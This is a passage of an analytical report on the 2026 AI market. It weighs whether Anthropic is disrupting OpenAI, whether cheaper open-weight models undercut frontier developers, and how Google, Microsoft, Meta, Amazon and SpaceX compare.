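The last column fits the theory best, but what it describes has barely begun. OpenAI's executives credit their recent gains among businesses to new products and models, and have given no figures for free users who brought ChatGPT into their offices. Free users are also expensive to serve, so OpenAI can't reach the bottom of the market cheaply, as disruptors usually can. Calling OpenAI an entrant is also awkward, because it was selling models to businesses before Anthropic was.

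### Simpler explanations

Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI for reasons other than disruption, such as better focus. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. OpenAI launched products that people didn't understand. According to The Decoder, its agent mode reportedly lost most of its users because they didn't know what it was for. If this explanation is right, OpenAI managed its effort badly and should recover once it concentrates.

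After cutting side projects in the spring, OpenAI gained on Anthropic from July to September. It lost ground again in October and November, although it was no less focused than before. Focus therefore helps to explain how Anthropic got ahead, but it can't explain the reversal in the autumn.

The quality and timing of the models explain those months better. Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with competitive models that overtake one another every few weeks, and he knows of no mechanism that would give any of them a lasting lead. Anthropic's quarterly growth is consistent with this. According to Hobart, revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, when Claude Code was taking off, and by 132% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth stayed at that pace in the second quarter and slowed sharply in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical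 use. OpenAI also struggled for a time after early testers disliked GPT-6.2 for coding.

Businesses have moved between Anthropic and OpenAI in both directions within a single year, which isn't the pattern disruption should produce. Once makers of desktop computers had adopted the smaller disk drive, they didn't go back to the larger one, even temporarily, when it improved.

The third explanation is that the market grew fast enough for both companies. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year while Anthropic's grew even faster, and many businesses now pay both. Hobart argues that the market may keep room for several large companies because AI needs very heavy investment. Industries with low capital costs and strong network effects tend to end up with one dominant firm, while those that need heavy investment can support several. Cloud computing, for example, has three companies with market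 shares above 10%. Charles River Associates, looking only at consumers, found in March that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all succeeding with different strategies.

A company can also lose sales to a competitor while its revenue grows. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its customers would have bought more from OpenAI, and OpenAI's revenue might have quadrupled instead of tripling. But Anthropic could have gained that share of a new market just by having a better product, without disrupting OpenAI.

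The three explanations fit together. Anthropic concentrated on coding, had the best coding models when agents first became reliable, and sold them into a market that grew 24-fold in a year. This account requires only that OpenAI had poor priorities and some weaker models, not that it had a special motive to neglect the market.

### Observations that would separate them

| What to watch | If Anthropic is disrupting OpenAI | If the simpler explanations are right | So far |
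|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending | Moves steadily to Anthropic | Swings with new models and prices | Moved towards OpenAI in the summer, back to Anthropic in the autumn |
| Businesses that adopt Claude | Drop OpenAI | Often pay both | At least half of those buying AI pay both |
| ChatGPT's audience | Stalls as Claude becomes good enough | Keeps growing | Grew from 900 million to 1.2 billion in ten months |
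| Source of Anthropic's growth | Shifts to office workers and households | Stays mainly with programmers | Mainly programmers |
| OpenAI's response | Leaves coding for customers it prefers | Competes for coding | Competes hard |

Most of the evidence favours the simpler explanations, but the growth of ChatGPT's audience is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who switch to Claude may keep using ChatGPT's free version and still count among its weekly users. Spending is a better measure of loyalty, and OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat from late September to late November. If consumer subscriptions caused that plateau, the case for disruption would be stronger than the table suggests. However, The Wall Street Journal partly blamed GPT-6.2, and OpenAI hasn't published how its revenue split between consumers and businesses in those months.

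The most useful figure would be the number of people who stop paying for ChatGPT and start paying for Claude. Neither company has published it, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how many personal subscribers it has. Researchers could estimate the number from household card records, as Ramp's payments data allow for businesses. Those records would also show whether people whose employers buy Cowork are more likely than others to pay for Claude at home, which d'Ornano's wedge would require to reach consumers.

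A rise in that number would not be a clear result on its own. If many subscribers left for Claude and OpenAI won some of them back by cutting its prices and improving Dots, that would be ordinary competition between two similar products. In a disruption, subscribers would leave while OpenAI's managers concluded, with good figures to support them, that advertising to the remaining free users was a better use of their computers.

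## Could cheaper models undercut both companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI may both be incumbents in Christensen's sense. They sell the most capable models at the highest prices, while dozens of other developers sell models that are somewhat worse and much cheaper. Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. A company that hosts such a model pays for computers but not for the research behind it, and hosts that offer the same model compete mostly on price. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the model they choose, had 131 companies running models on its platform by November, up from 78 a year earlier, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

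### Mukunda's argument

Gautam Mukunda, who counted Christensen as a friend and mentor, argued in February 2026 that cheaper models could undercut both companies. His Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, starts with the cost of developing frontier models, the most capable of their time. Developers pay researchers extraordinary sums and buy chips that quickly lose value. OpenAI spent $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025, nearly half its revenue, and had pledged $1.4 trillion for data centres. To recover that money, developers have to keep raising capability and concentrate on customers who will pay for it. A company that sells the equivalent of last year's best model avoids the cost of getting there first, so it can charge far less and still make a profit.

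Mukunda thinks falling token prices don't rescue the leaders, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and so use many more tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar effect in what buyers pay. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. The estimated rate of decline in the adjusted price is fragile, since it changed by about two-thirds when Zhu left out benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data.

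Customers need only so much disk storage, but they may always have a use for more intelligence. If so, no model would exceed their needs. Mukunda answers that the theory of disruption only requires models to improve faster than some customers need, and those customers to make up most of the market. He makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, which he thinks would follow different economic rules.

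Mukunda's evidence for overshooting is weak. When OpenAI retired an older model, GPT-4o, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users were still choosing it each day, and some of them protested. Mukunda treats these 800,000 people as customers who had more capability than they wanted. But they were a tiny share of the market, and they missed the model's warm manner, which is different from wanting something cheaper and simpler. Benedict Evans found that most ChatGPT users use it only lightly, which supports Mukunda better.

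The meaning of "most of the market" also depends on whether one counts customers or money. If 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two companies' business revenue, as Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian estimates, nearly all the remaining businesses could switch to cheaper models and Anthropic and OpenAI would still keep most of their business sales.

### Selland's overshoot index

In *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (Christensen Institute, November 2026), Chris Selland looks for overshooting in what developers buy. Selland's "overshoot index" uses daily counts of the tokens that each model handles on OpenRouter, and by late October it covered more than 190 trillion tokens a week. Selland prefers these records to benchmarks and to developers' own claims. Selland also mentions building a World Cup forecasting system earlier in the year that needed no large frontier model.

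*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026), an earlier report on the same data, sorts about six weeks of traffic from August and September by price. About 80% of tokens went to models priced at less than $1 per million tokens read, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. Sorting the same traffic by the price of tokens written puts 57% under $1 and 10.5% above $5. The second count matters more for customers' bills, because written tokens cost much more and reasoning models produce a lot of them.

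A price cut on one model accounted for the fall in volume that Selland at first took as a sign that buyers were abandoning expensive models. The share of tokens going to models priced at $5 or more fell from 6.1% to 2.4% in five weeks, and their volume fell by 34% while total traffic grew by 68%. One developer had cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50 and then to $2, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the top price band, more than the band's entire decline. Had that price stayed constant, volume in the band would have risen by 2%. Its share of the total would still have fallen, to about 3.7%, because cheaper models attracted nearly all the new traffic.

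Several expensive models also seemed to lose all their users because OpenRouter lists only its 50 busiest models and groups the rest together. Four models that dropped off the list had handled 1.07 trillion tokens a week, and their successors joined it with 1.09 trillion. Selland concludes that cheap models took usage from mid-priced ones, which looks more like ordinary price competition than falling demand for the best models.

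Usage data also cannot show whether models overshoot what customers need, because the data record which model a customer chose, not what the job required. One manager may buy an expensive model because it is the safe choice, while another may buy a cheap one and put up with poor results. Selland proposes testing every model, from the most expensive to the cheapest, on real business tasks such as extracting fields from forms, with a pass mark published in advance.

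OpenRouter's users are also unlike typical business buyers. Most are developers, and a service that makes models easy to compare attracts people who care about price. Users outside the United States don't fully explain the difference, because Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026).

Ramp's payment data cover more ordinary US businesses and show a smaller shift. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of these businesses' usage had fallen from 53% to 45% by early September. On OpenRouter, open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. The two measures differ, since a model can be cheap without being open-weight, but both indicate a shift toward cheaper models.

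### The gap in capability and price

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). The lag had averaged three months until late 2025, so open models have not been catching up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December.

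Amazon released Ergo, another open-weight model, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) gives these figures and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead on two other coding tests.

Broader comparisons also find large savings for a modest loss of capability. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-priced models at 90% of the flagships' capability for a sixth of the cost. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that six models popular on OpenRouter reached about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. A model that scores 77% may do all of a simple job and none of a hard one, so the score isn't the share of a customer's work that the model can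 do.

Customers still pay a large premium for closed models. In October, OpenRouter's users paid an average of 52 cents per million tokens for closed models and 8.4 cents for open ones, a ratio of 6.2. In January the prices were $1.21 and 28 cents, a ratio of 4.3. Nicolas argues that buyers pay extra for whichever model is ahead, and that Anthropic and OpenAI release new models about every eight weeks, half the time open models take to catch up.

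Part of the increase may come from a change in what people use the models for. Text that a model has already processed costs about an eighth as much as new text. If agents, which reread a lot of text, moved to open models faster than other users, the average price of open models would have dropped even if no host had changed its rates.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later. Individual models get cheaper by only about 10% a year in Zhu's data, so customers get most of the saving by switching models.

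### The cost of a successful task

Suppose an attempt at one of Amazon's coding tasks costs $2 with Opus 5.5 and 20 cents with Ergo. Dividing each price by the share of tasks passed gives

*Opus 5.5: $2.00 ÷ 0.85 = $2.35 per success*

*Ergo: $0.20 ÷ 0.65 = $0.31 per success*

Ergo is about 7.6 times cheaper, and the ratio is the same whatever price one assumes for Opus. But this sum treats a failure as free apart from the tokens. In practice someone has to notice the failure and repair it, so a fuller estimate is

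*cost per task = price of an attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure*

| Cost of finding and repairing a failure | Opus 5.5, per task | Ergo, per task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| $5 | $2.75 | $1.95 |
| $9 | $3.35 | $3.35 |
| $50 | $9.50 | $17.70 |

The cheaper model loses its advantage once a failure costs more than $9, or between five and six minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. The break-even point is always 4.5 times the price of an attempt with Opus, so it is lower for less expensive attempts.

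Automatic tests change the result because they find failures at almost no cost. A company could give every task to Ergo and pass only the failures to Opus. That would cost 90 cents a task (20 cents plus 35% of $2), less than half the price of using Opus for everything. It would solve about as many tasks as Opus alone, provided that Opus does as well on the tasks Ergo fails as if it had tried them first.

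Rerunning Ergo would help less than you would expect from the 65%. If it lacks the skill for a third of the tasks, a second attempt will usually fail too. The calculation also leaves out speed and negotiated discounts, and Amazon chose the test for its own model. A weak model may cost more to run. Tomás Hernando Kofman, whose company Not Diamond chooses models for corporate customers, told Fortune (2026) that smaller models can take longer to do the same amount of work.

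Stronger models have an even bigger advantage on long tasks. In October, agents on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns per conversation. A model that makes one unrecoverable mistake in every 1,000 turns finishes about 89% of jobs of that length, while a model that makes one in every 200 finishes about 57%. A difference in reliability that is barely noticeable in a chat can therefore determine whether an agent is worth using, and the error may surface only after hours of work.

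### Do customers keep buying the newest models?

Models less than six months old brought in 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. This is the main evidence that demand keeps moving to better models. Kedrosky doubts that the shift can last, because he expects models to become more alike and premium prices to fall.

The figure shows that Anthropic's customers upgrade, but not that they need to. Six months usually covers about three releases, so the 80% includes customers who simply move to each new default model. It also includes those who upgrade to save money.

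Spending by customers who can switch easily is better evidence. Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, runs a service much like OpenRouter's, so its customers can change models with little effort. In May, DeepSeek's share of the tokens passing through the service rose from under 1% to 17%, but its share of spending stayed near 1%, so its users paid about a twentieth as much per token as everyone else. Anthropic took 65% of all spending, up from 61% in April. Its share was 70% to 80% in generating apps, running back-office agents and coding, which Vercel calls high-stakes uses.

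OpenRouter's figures show the same split. Closed models handled less than a quarter of its tokens in late November but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. Most of the tokens that moved to open models had brought in little revenue for the companies that lost them.

### The leaders sell cheap models too

Cheaper models can also come from the large developers themselves. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written (Tunguz, 2026). OpenAI's flagship at the time, Sol, cost $5 and $30. Tunguz argues that each large developer needs a model in every price tier, because companies increasingly use routers, software that sends each request to a suitable model. Without a cheap model, a developer would lose simple requests to cheaper rivals such as DeepSeek.

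Ensemble Health, which handles billing for hospitals, moved work from an OpenAI frontier model to another OpenAI model that cost a twenty-third as much, according to the newsletter CO/AI. OpenAI kept the customer but would have lost about 96% of the revenue from that work if the number of tokens stayed the same. OpenAI's Luna costs one twenty-fifth as much as its Sol, so a customer who moved a $1 million workload from Sol to Luna would pay $40,000. OpenAI would need 25 times as much work to earn the same revenue.

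The leaders therefore have a reason to neglect cheap models, as Christensen's incumbents neglected cheap products, especially while computing power is scarce and demanding customers pay more for it. OpenAI is competing anyway. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) attributes the fall in average token prices since mid-May to frontier developers trying to win back share. Unlike the makers of 8-inch drives, OpenAI already sells a cheap product that some of its customers prefer.

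Cheaper models don't necessarily win. In August OpenAI had one model among the ten most used on OpenRouter and Anthropic had none. By early December Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, behind two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The most used of these handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week.

### Which work can cheaper models do?

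According to The Next Web (2026), companies that choose models by task tend to look for the cheapest one that is good enough. They send summaries and multi-step reasoning to different models. One useful test is to try a new frontier model on a job. If the results don't improve, practitioners call the job "intelligence-saturated". This is a practical version of overshooting, and it applies to individual jobs more than to whole customers. The same company may get more capability than it needs for sorting invoices and too little for redesigning its software.

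| Work | Are cheaper models good enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Usually | Buyers already send them to cheaper models |
| Reading thousands of papers or contracts | Often | CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that volume matters more than brilliance here |
| Hospital billing | Yes, in one reported case | Ensemble Health's switch |
| Coding tasks that tests can check | Often, with a stronger model for the failures | Ergo's 65% pass rate |
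| Coding and back-office agents that work over many steps | Often not | Customers on Vercel still spend most of their money on Claude |
| Software architecture, security design and the hardest reasoning | No | Tunguz and Fortune both put the frontier models ahead |

The top half of the table includes much of what office workers ask for, and a cheap model may already be good enough for many of them. That is a problem for Anthropic's plan to spread from programmers to other staff. The leaders' remaining advantage there would be the product around the model, including its connections to email and files, but a company can put a cheap model inside its own product.

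If the four-month lag holds, open models will also become able to do more and more of the work in the lower rows. Anthropic and OpenAI would then depend on customers finding harder work as fast as the old work becomes cheap. Customers did so for most of 2026. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, although the average price per token fell by 84%.

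That growth weakened in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use rose 39% in the four weeks to mid-November, while spending barely changed. Each 1% fall in price came with about 5.5% more use in the second quarter, but 1.2% more in the fourth. If that figure fell below 1%, lower prices would shrink total spending. Four weeks of data from price-conscious developers can't establish that businesses in general have run out of harder work. Ramp's customers spent more on Anthropic in November, though less on OpenAI.

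## How do Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX compare?

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX also develop AI models, and each has another large business to help pay for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have to cover their costs from AI sales or raise money from investors. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its stock-market listing, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, for a total of $93.5 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes that much operating profit in about seven months at its third-quarter rate.

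### Model strength and the other four points

The companies differ in who pays them, how their products reach users, who owns the computing hardware, what other business funds the AI work and how strong their models are. Model strength is the hardest to judge, because the ranking depends on the test and changes with almost every release. The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On 27 October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held the top five positions, and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62 points), Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59) (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI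 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Ordinary users notice much smaller differences. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Carbon led in the week to 15 November with 1,526 points. Meta's Muse Wonder was third with 1,511 and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth with 1,507, according to 凤凰网. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so Carbon's 19-point lead over Opus means voters would prefer it about 53 times in 100. None of the top eight models came from OpenAI, although GPT-6.2 Astra probably arrived too late for that week's vote. OpenAI still has the largest audience, so answer quality explains little about which assistant people use.

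| Company | Who pays | How the product reaches users | Who owns the computing hardware | What else funds the AI work | How strong the models are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly businesses, by the token | Claude Code, direct sales, cloud marketplaces | Mostly suppliers, several of them rivals | Nothing | First on the index |
| OpenAI | Businesses, then consumers; some advertisers | ChatGPT | Mostly suppliers, including Microsoft | Nothing | Second, about 62 |
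| Google | Advertisers, cloud customers, subscribers | Search, Android, Workspace, the Gemini app | Google, which also designs chips | Search advertising | Third, 60 |
| Microsoft | Businesses that use Office | Office, Windows, GitHub | Mostly Microsoft | Office software and cloud | Uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models beside its own cheaper ones |
| Meta | Advertisers; later, shops | Muse and Meta's social apps | Mostly Meta | Advertising | Close to the leaders in Arena votes |
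| Amazon | Cloud customers | Its cloud marketplace | Amazon, which also designs chips | Online shops and cloud | Behind Claude, but cheap |
| SpaceX | Programmers, businesses, subscribers | Grok Build, the social network X | SpaceX | Rockets and satellite internet | Ahead of Carbon on one office-work test |

### Google

Google can reach people who weren't looking for an AI assistant because it has built Gemini into its search engine, Android phones and its Workspace email and office software. The separate Gemini app passed a billion monthly users by October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are counted weekly, which gives a lower figure than a monthly count would, so its lead is larger than it looks. But Gemini has been catching up. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that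 Gemini received 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't publish the size of its panel, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Alphabet can wait for Gemini to make money. Its third-quarter revenue included $63.4 billion from search and related advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, which had doubled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating profit of $40.6 billion was about three times OpenAI's operating loss. Alphabet expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*. It also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

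Even Google rations computing. Since 9 October, people with free Gemini accounts have been able to use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had before. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said agents would come to Search next, "followed by monetization". Alphabet does not disclose how many people pay for its AI subscriptions or how much revenue the Gemini app earns.

Google is weaker with businesses. Other companies' software and Google's direct customers send its models nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 320 trillion a week, more than all the models on OpenRouter handled in late October. Yet Menlo Ventures estimates that Google gets only 9% of business spending on model APIs. Two likely reasons are that much of Google's traffic goes to cheap models and that it trails in coding. On Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, a large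 improvement for Google, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 62. Carbon was open only to selected users at the time.

### Microsoft

Microsoft sells AI mainly to businesses that already pay for Word, Excel and Outlook. Its assistant, Copilot, works inside those programs, and GitHub Copilot does a similar job for programmers. In September Microsoft announced a single Copilot app with a coding tool, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It is also moving more of its AI pricing to usage-based billing (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app*). This combination looks a lot like Anthropic's Claude Code, Cowork and payment by the token, but Microsoft is offering it to people who already work in Office.

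Microsoft has defended its office software better than its coding tools. Many companies left GitHub Copilot for Claude Code last winter, but use of Claude inside Office for jobs such as sorting email has stalled, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*. The figures are Microsoft's own, and the company had a motive to make them public, since they surfaced a week after Anthropic's push into office software had alarmed its investors. The finding is still plausible because people writing in Word can use Copilot without installing anything.

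Microsoft gets many of its best models from other companies. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and owned about 27% of the company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models until customers complained in the summer of 2025 that it was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. According to Parekh, Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. Lamanna says this was "heresy" at the time because Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's.

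Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Microsoft will switch Claude on by default for Copilot users in Britain on 9 December, according to Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026). At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft also released its own MAI models for coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription. Its sales pitch for them is cost per task, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026). Microsoft can therefore do well without the best model, as long as another company will sell it one.

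### Meta

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel, on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promotes it as an agent "built for everyone". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that a quarter of them use it daily, which is about 2.5 million people. He said shopping was the most common use and the average purchase was over $200.

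Muse is free unless a user wants more tokens or a more advanced model, whereas Dots and Duet are open only to subscribers. Meta plans to charge the seller a fee when Muse helps to complete a purchase, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta hasn't announced the rate. If the fee were 5%, a $200 purchase would bring in $10. By the earlier estimate for Duet, checking someone's accounts every three hours costs about $39 a year in computing. Four such purchases a year would cover the checks, but not the computing used for the shopping.

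Shops have to agree to deal with shoppers' AI agents. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. But shops would lose some control over how customers find and compare products, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven.

Meta funds its AI work from advertising, with $63.1 billion of revenue in the third quarter. It spent almost $35 billion on data centres and equipment in those three months, and $2.1 billion more cash flowed out than came in. Meta is also trying to sell to businesses. On 28 September it created a unit called Meta Enterprise Platform under CJ Desai (Meta, 2026), and a day later Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse for small firms. Meta has given no sales figures for either. Millions of small firms already buy its advertising, so it can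 reach them more easily than most AI developers can. Its Muse Wonder model is also competitive, scoring 1,659 on Artificial Analysis' office-work test, against 1,609 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Amazon

Amazon earns money from AI whether or not its own models are good. Its cloud division rents out computers, including some with its own Trainium chips, and sells access to other developers' models, including Claude. Amazon also owns 14.6% of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). That stake of 1.94 billion shares was worth about $161 billion at the listing price, and Amazon had invested about $18 billion.

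Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares. It can convert them only while it owns 12% or less, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing. The value of the notes is uncertain. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that their valuations of the notes differ by $15.7 billion.

Amazon's own Nova and Ergo models compete with Claude mainly on price. Ergo is open-weight, so anyone can run it elsewhere, but many companies will probably find it easiest to run it on Amazon's computers. If a customer chose Ergo over Claude, Amazon would lose part of its fee but probably keep the customer. Amazon is weaker with consumers. Its Alexa assistant is in millions of homes but has nothing like ChatGPT's following.

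### SpaceX

SpaceX makes rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. It also owns the social network X and xAI, which develops the Grok models. Many people first encounter Grok on X. Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on the office-work test, between Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder, so SpaceX is competitive with Google and Meta on that kind of task.

SpaceX gained a direct relationship with programmers by buying the code editor Cursor, which it has renamed Grok Build. When the editor's users use Grok, SpaceX doesn't have to buy tokens from a rival. The deal's success depends on whether programmers like Grok as much as the models it replaces. If they don't, SpaceX will have to keep buying tokens from its rivals or lose users to Claude Code and Codex.

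SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's suppliers of computing power, although Anthropic's coding tool competes with Grok Build. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through 2029, according to The State of AI, a secondary source. The deal suggests that SpaceX has built more capacity than Grok's customers need.

### When a supplier is also a shareholder and a rival

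Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she ran the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

The influence behind the conflicts comes from contracts and has little to do with shareholder votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as mainly strategic business partners, and their shares generally gain a vote only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, although it pays only as they deliver the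 capacity.

Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor. It has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google also resells Claude to businesses while offering them its own model, Gemini.

Google's resale fee isn't public, but a rough minimum can be estimated. Cloud marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Lichtenberg cites Bloomberg's finding that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in that half-year, so the providers kept on average at least 35 cents of each dollar. The table assumes that Google's fee is 35% and that serving either model costs 15 cents per dollar of sales. It shows what Google keeps when a customer spends $100, before research and staff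 costs. It leaves out the rent for computing, which Anthropic owes in any case.

| The customer buys | Google keeps |
|---|---|
| Gemini | $85 |
| Claude through Google's cloud | $42 ($35 fee and a $7 share of Anthropic's profit) |
| Claude directly from Anthropic | $11 (share of Anthropic's profit) |

Google does best when it sells Gemini, but it still does well when a customer insists on Claude and buys it through Google's cloud. So it has less reason than an ordinary rival to want Anthropic to fail, but good reason to stop Anthropic from dealing with customers directly.

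Anthropic's dependence gives Google other advantages. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and that they may give scarce computing power to their own products or to other developers they have invested in. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google runs one of the channels that determine Anthropic's revenue. There is no public evidence that Google has used these advantages against Anthropic. Having several suppliers also protects Anthropic, because no single one can cut off all its computing power.

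OpenAI's experience with Microsoft has been harsher. Microsoft was its main backer and cloud provider, and put its models into Office. Microsoft then added Anthropic's models to Copilot, and in July 2026 it moved some features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft controls the software that chooses a model for each task, so it can switch models without asking its customers to change anything. It did so despite its large stake in OpenAI, evidently because a better or cheaper Copilot mattered more to it than the sales OpenAI would lose. OpenAI now sells its own agents to the same offices.

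Microsoft later invested in Anthropic too, promising up to $5 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's minimum commitment has since grown to $44.9 billion. OpenAI's experience suggests that neither the investment nor the spending will guarantee Claude a place in Copilot.

### Consumer agents and business agents

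Google probably has the strongest position for consumer agents. A useful household agent needs access to someone's email, calendar, phone and payments, and Google already runs all of these for a great many people. It can also afford to give an agent away, because it makes its own chips and has large profits. The Comscore figures suggest that people will switch to Gemini when it is easily available to them.

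The case for Google rests more on what it owns than on what its agents have done. Pichai says people already use Gemini for complex tasks, but he gave no numbers, and the agents in Search have not launched. OpenAI has more users, many of whom already pay, and Dots are on sale. Meta has the best public evidence that people will let an agent spend their money, although 2.5 million daily users is few for Meta. If Google delays, either company could get people into the habit of using its agents first.

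Anthropic has the strongest position for business agents, and the evidence is better because it is based on spending. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, Anthropic receives more than half of what businesses spend on model APIs and on AI coding tools. Its models also rank first on Artificial Analysis' index, though not on every test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was strong but expensive.

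Anthropic's lead is mostly in coding, and Microsoft is better placed for ordinary office work. Microsoft already has employers' documents, a contract with them and their IT departments' approval. If business agents spread beyond programmers mainly through Office, Anthropic could still earn money by supplying models to Copilot. But Microsoft would decide how many tasks went to Claude, and it could use its own MAI models to negotiate a lower price.
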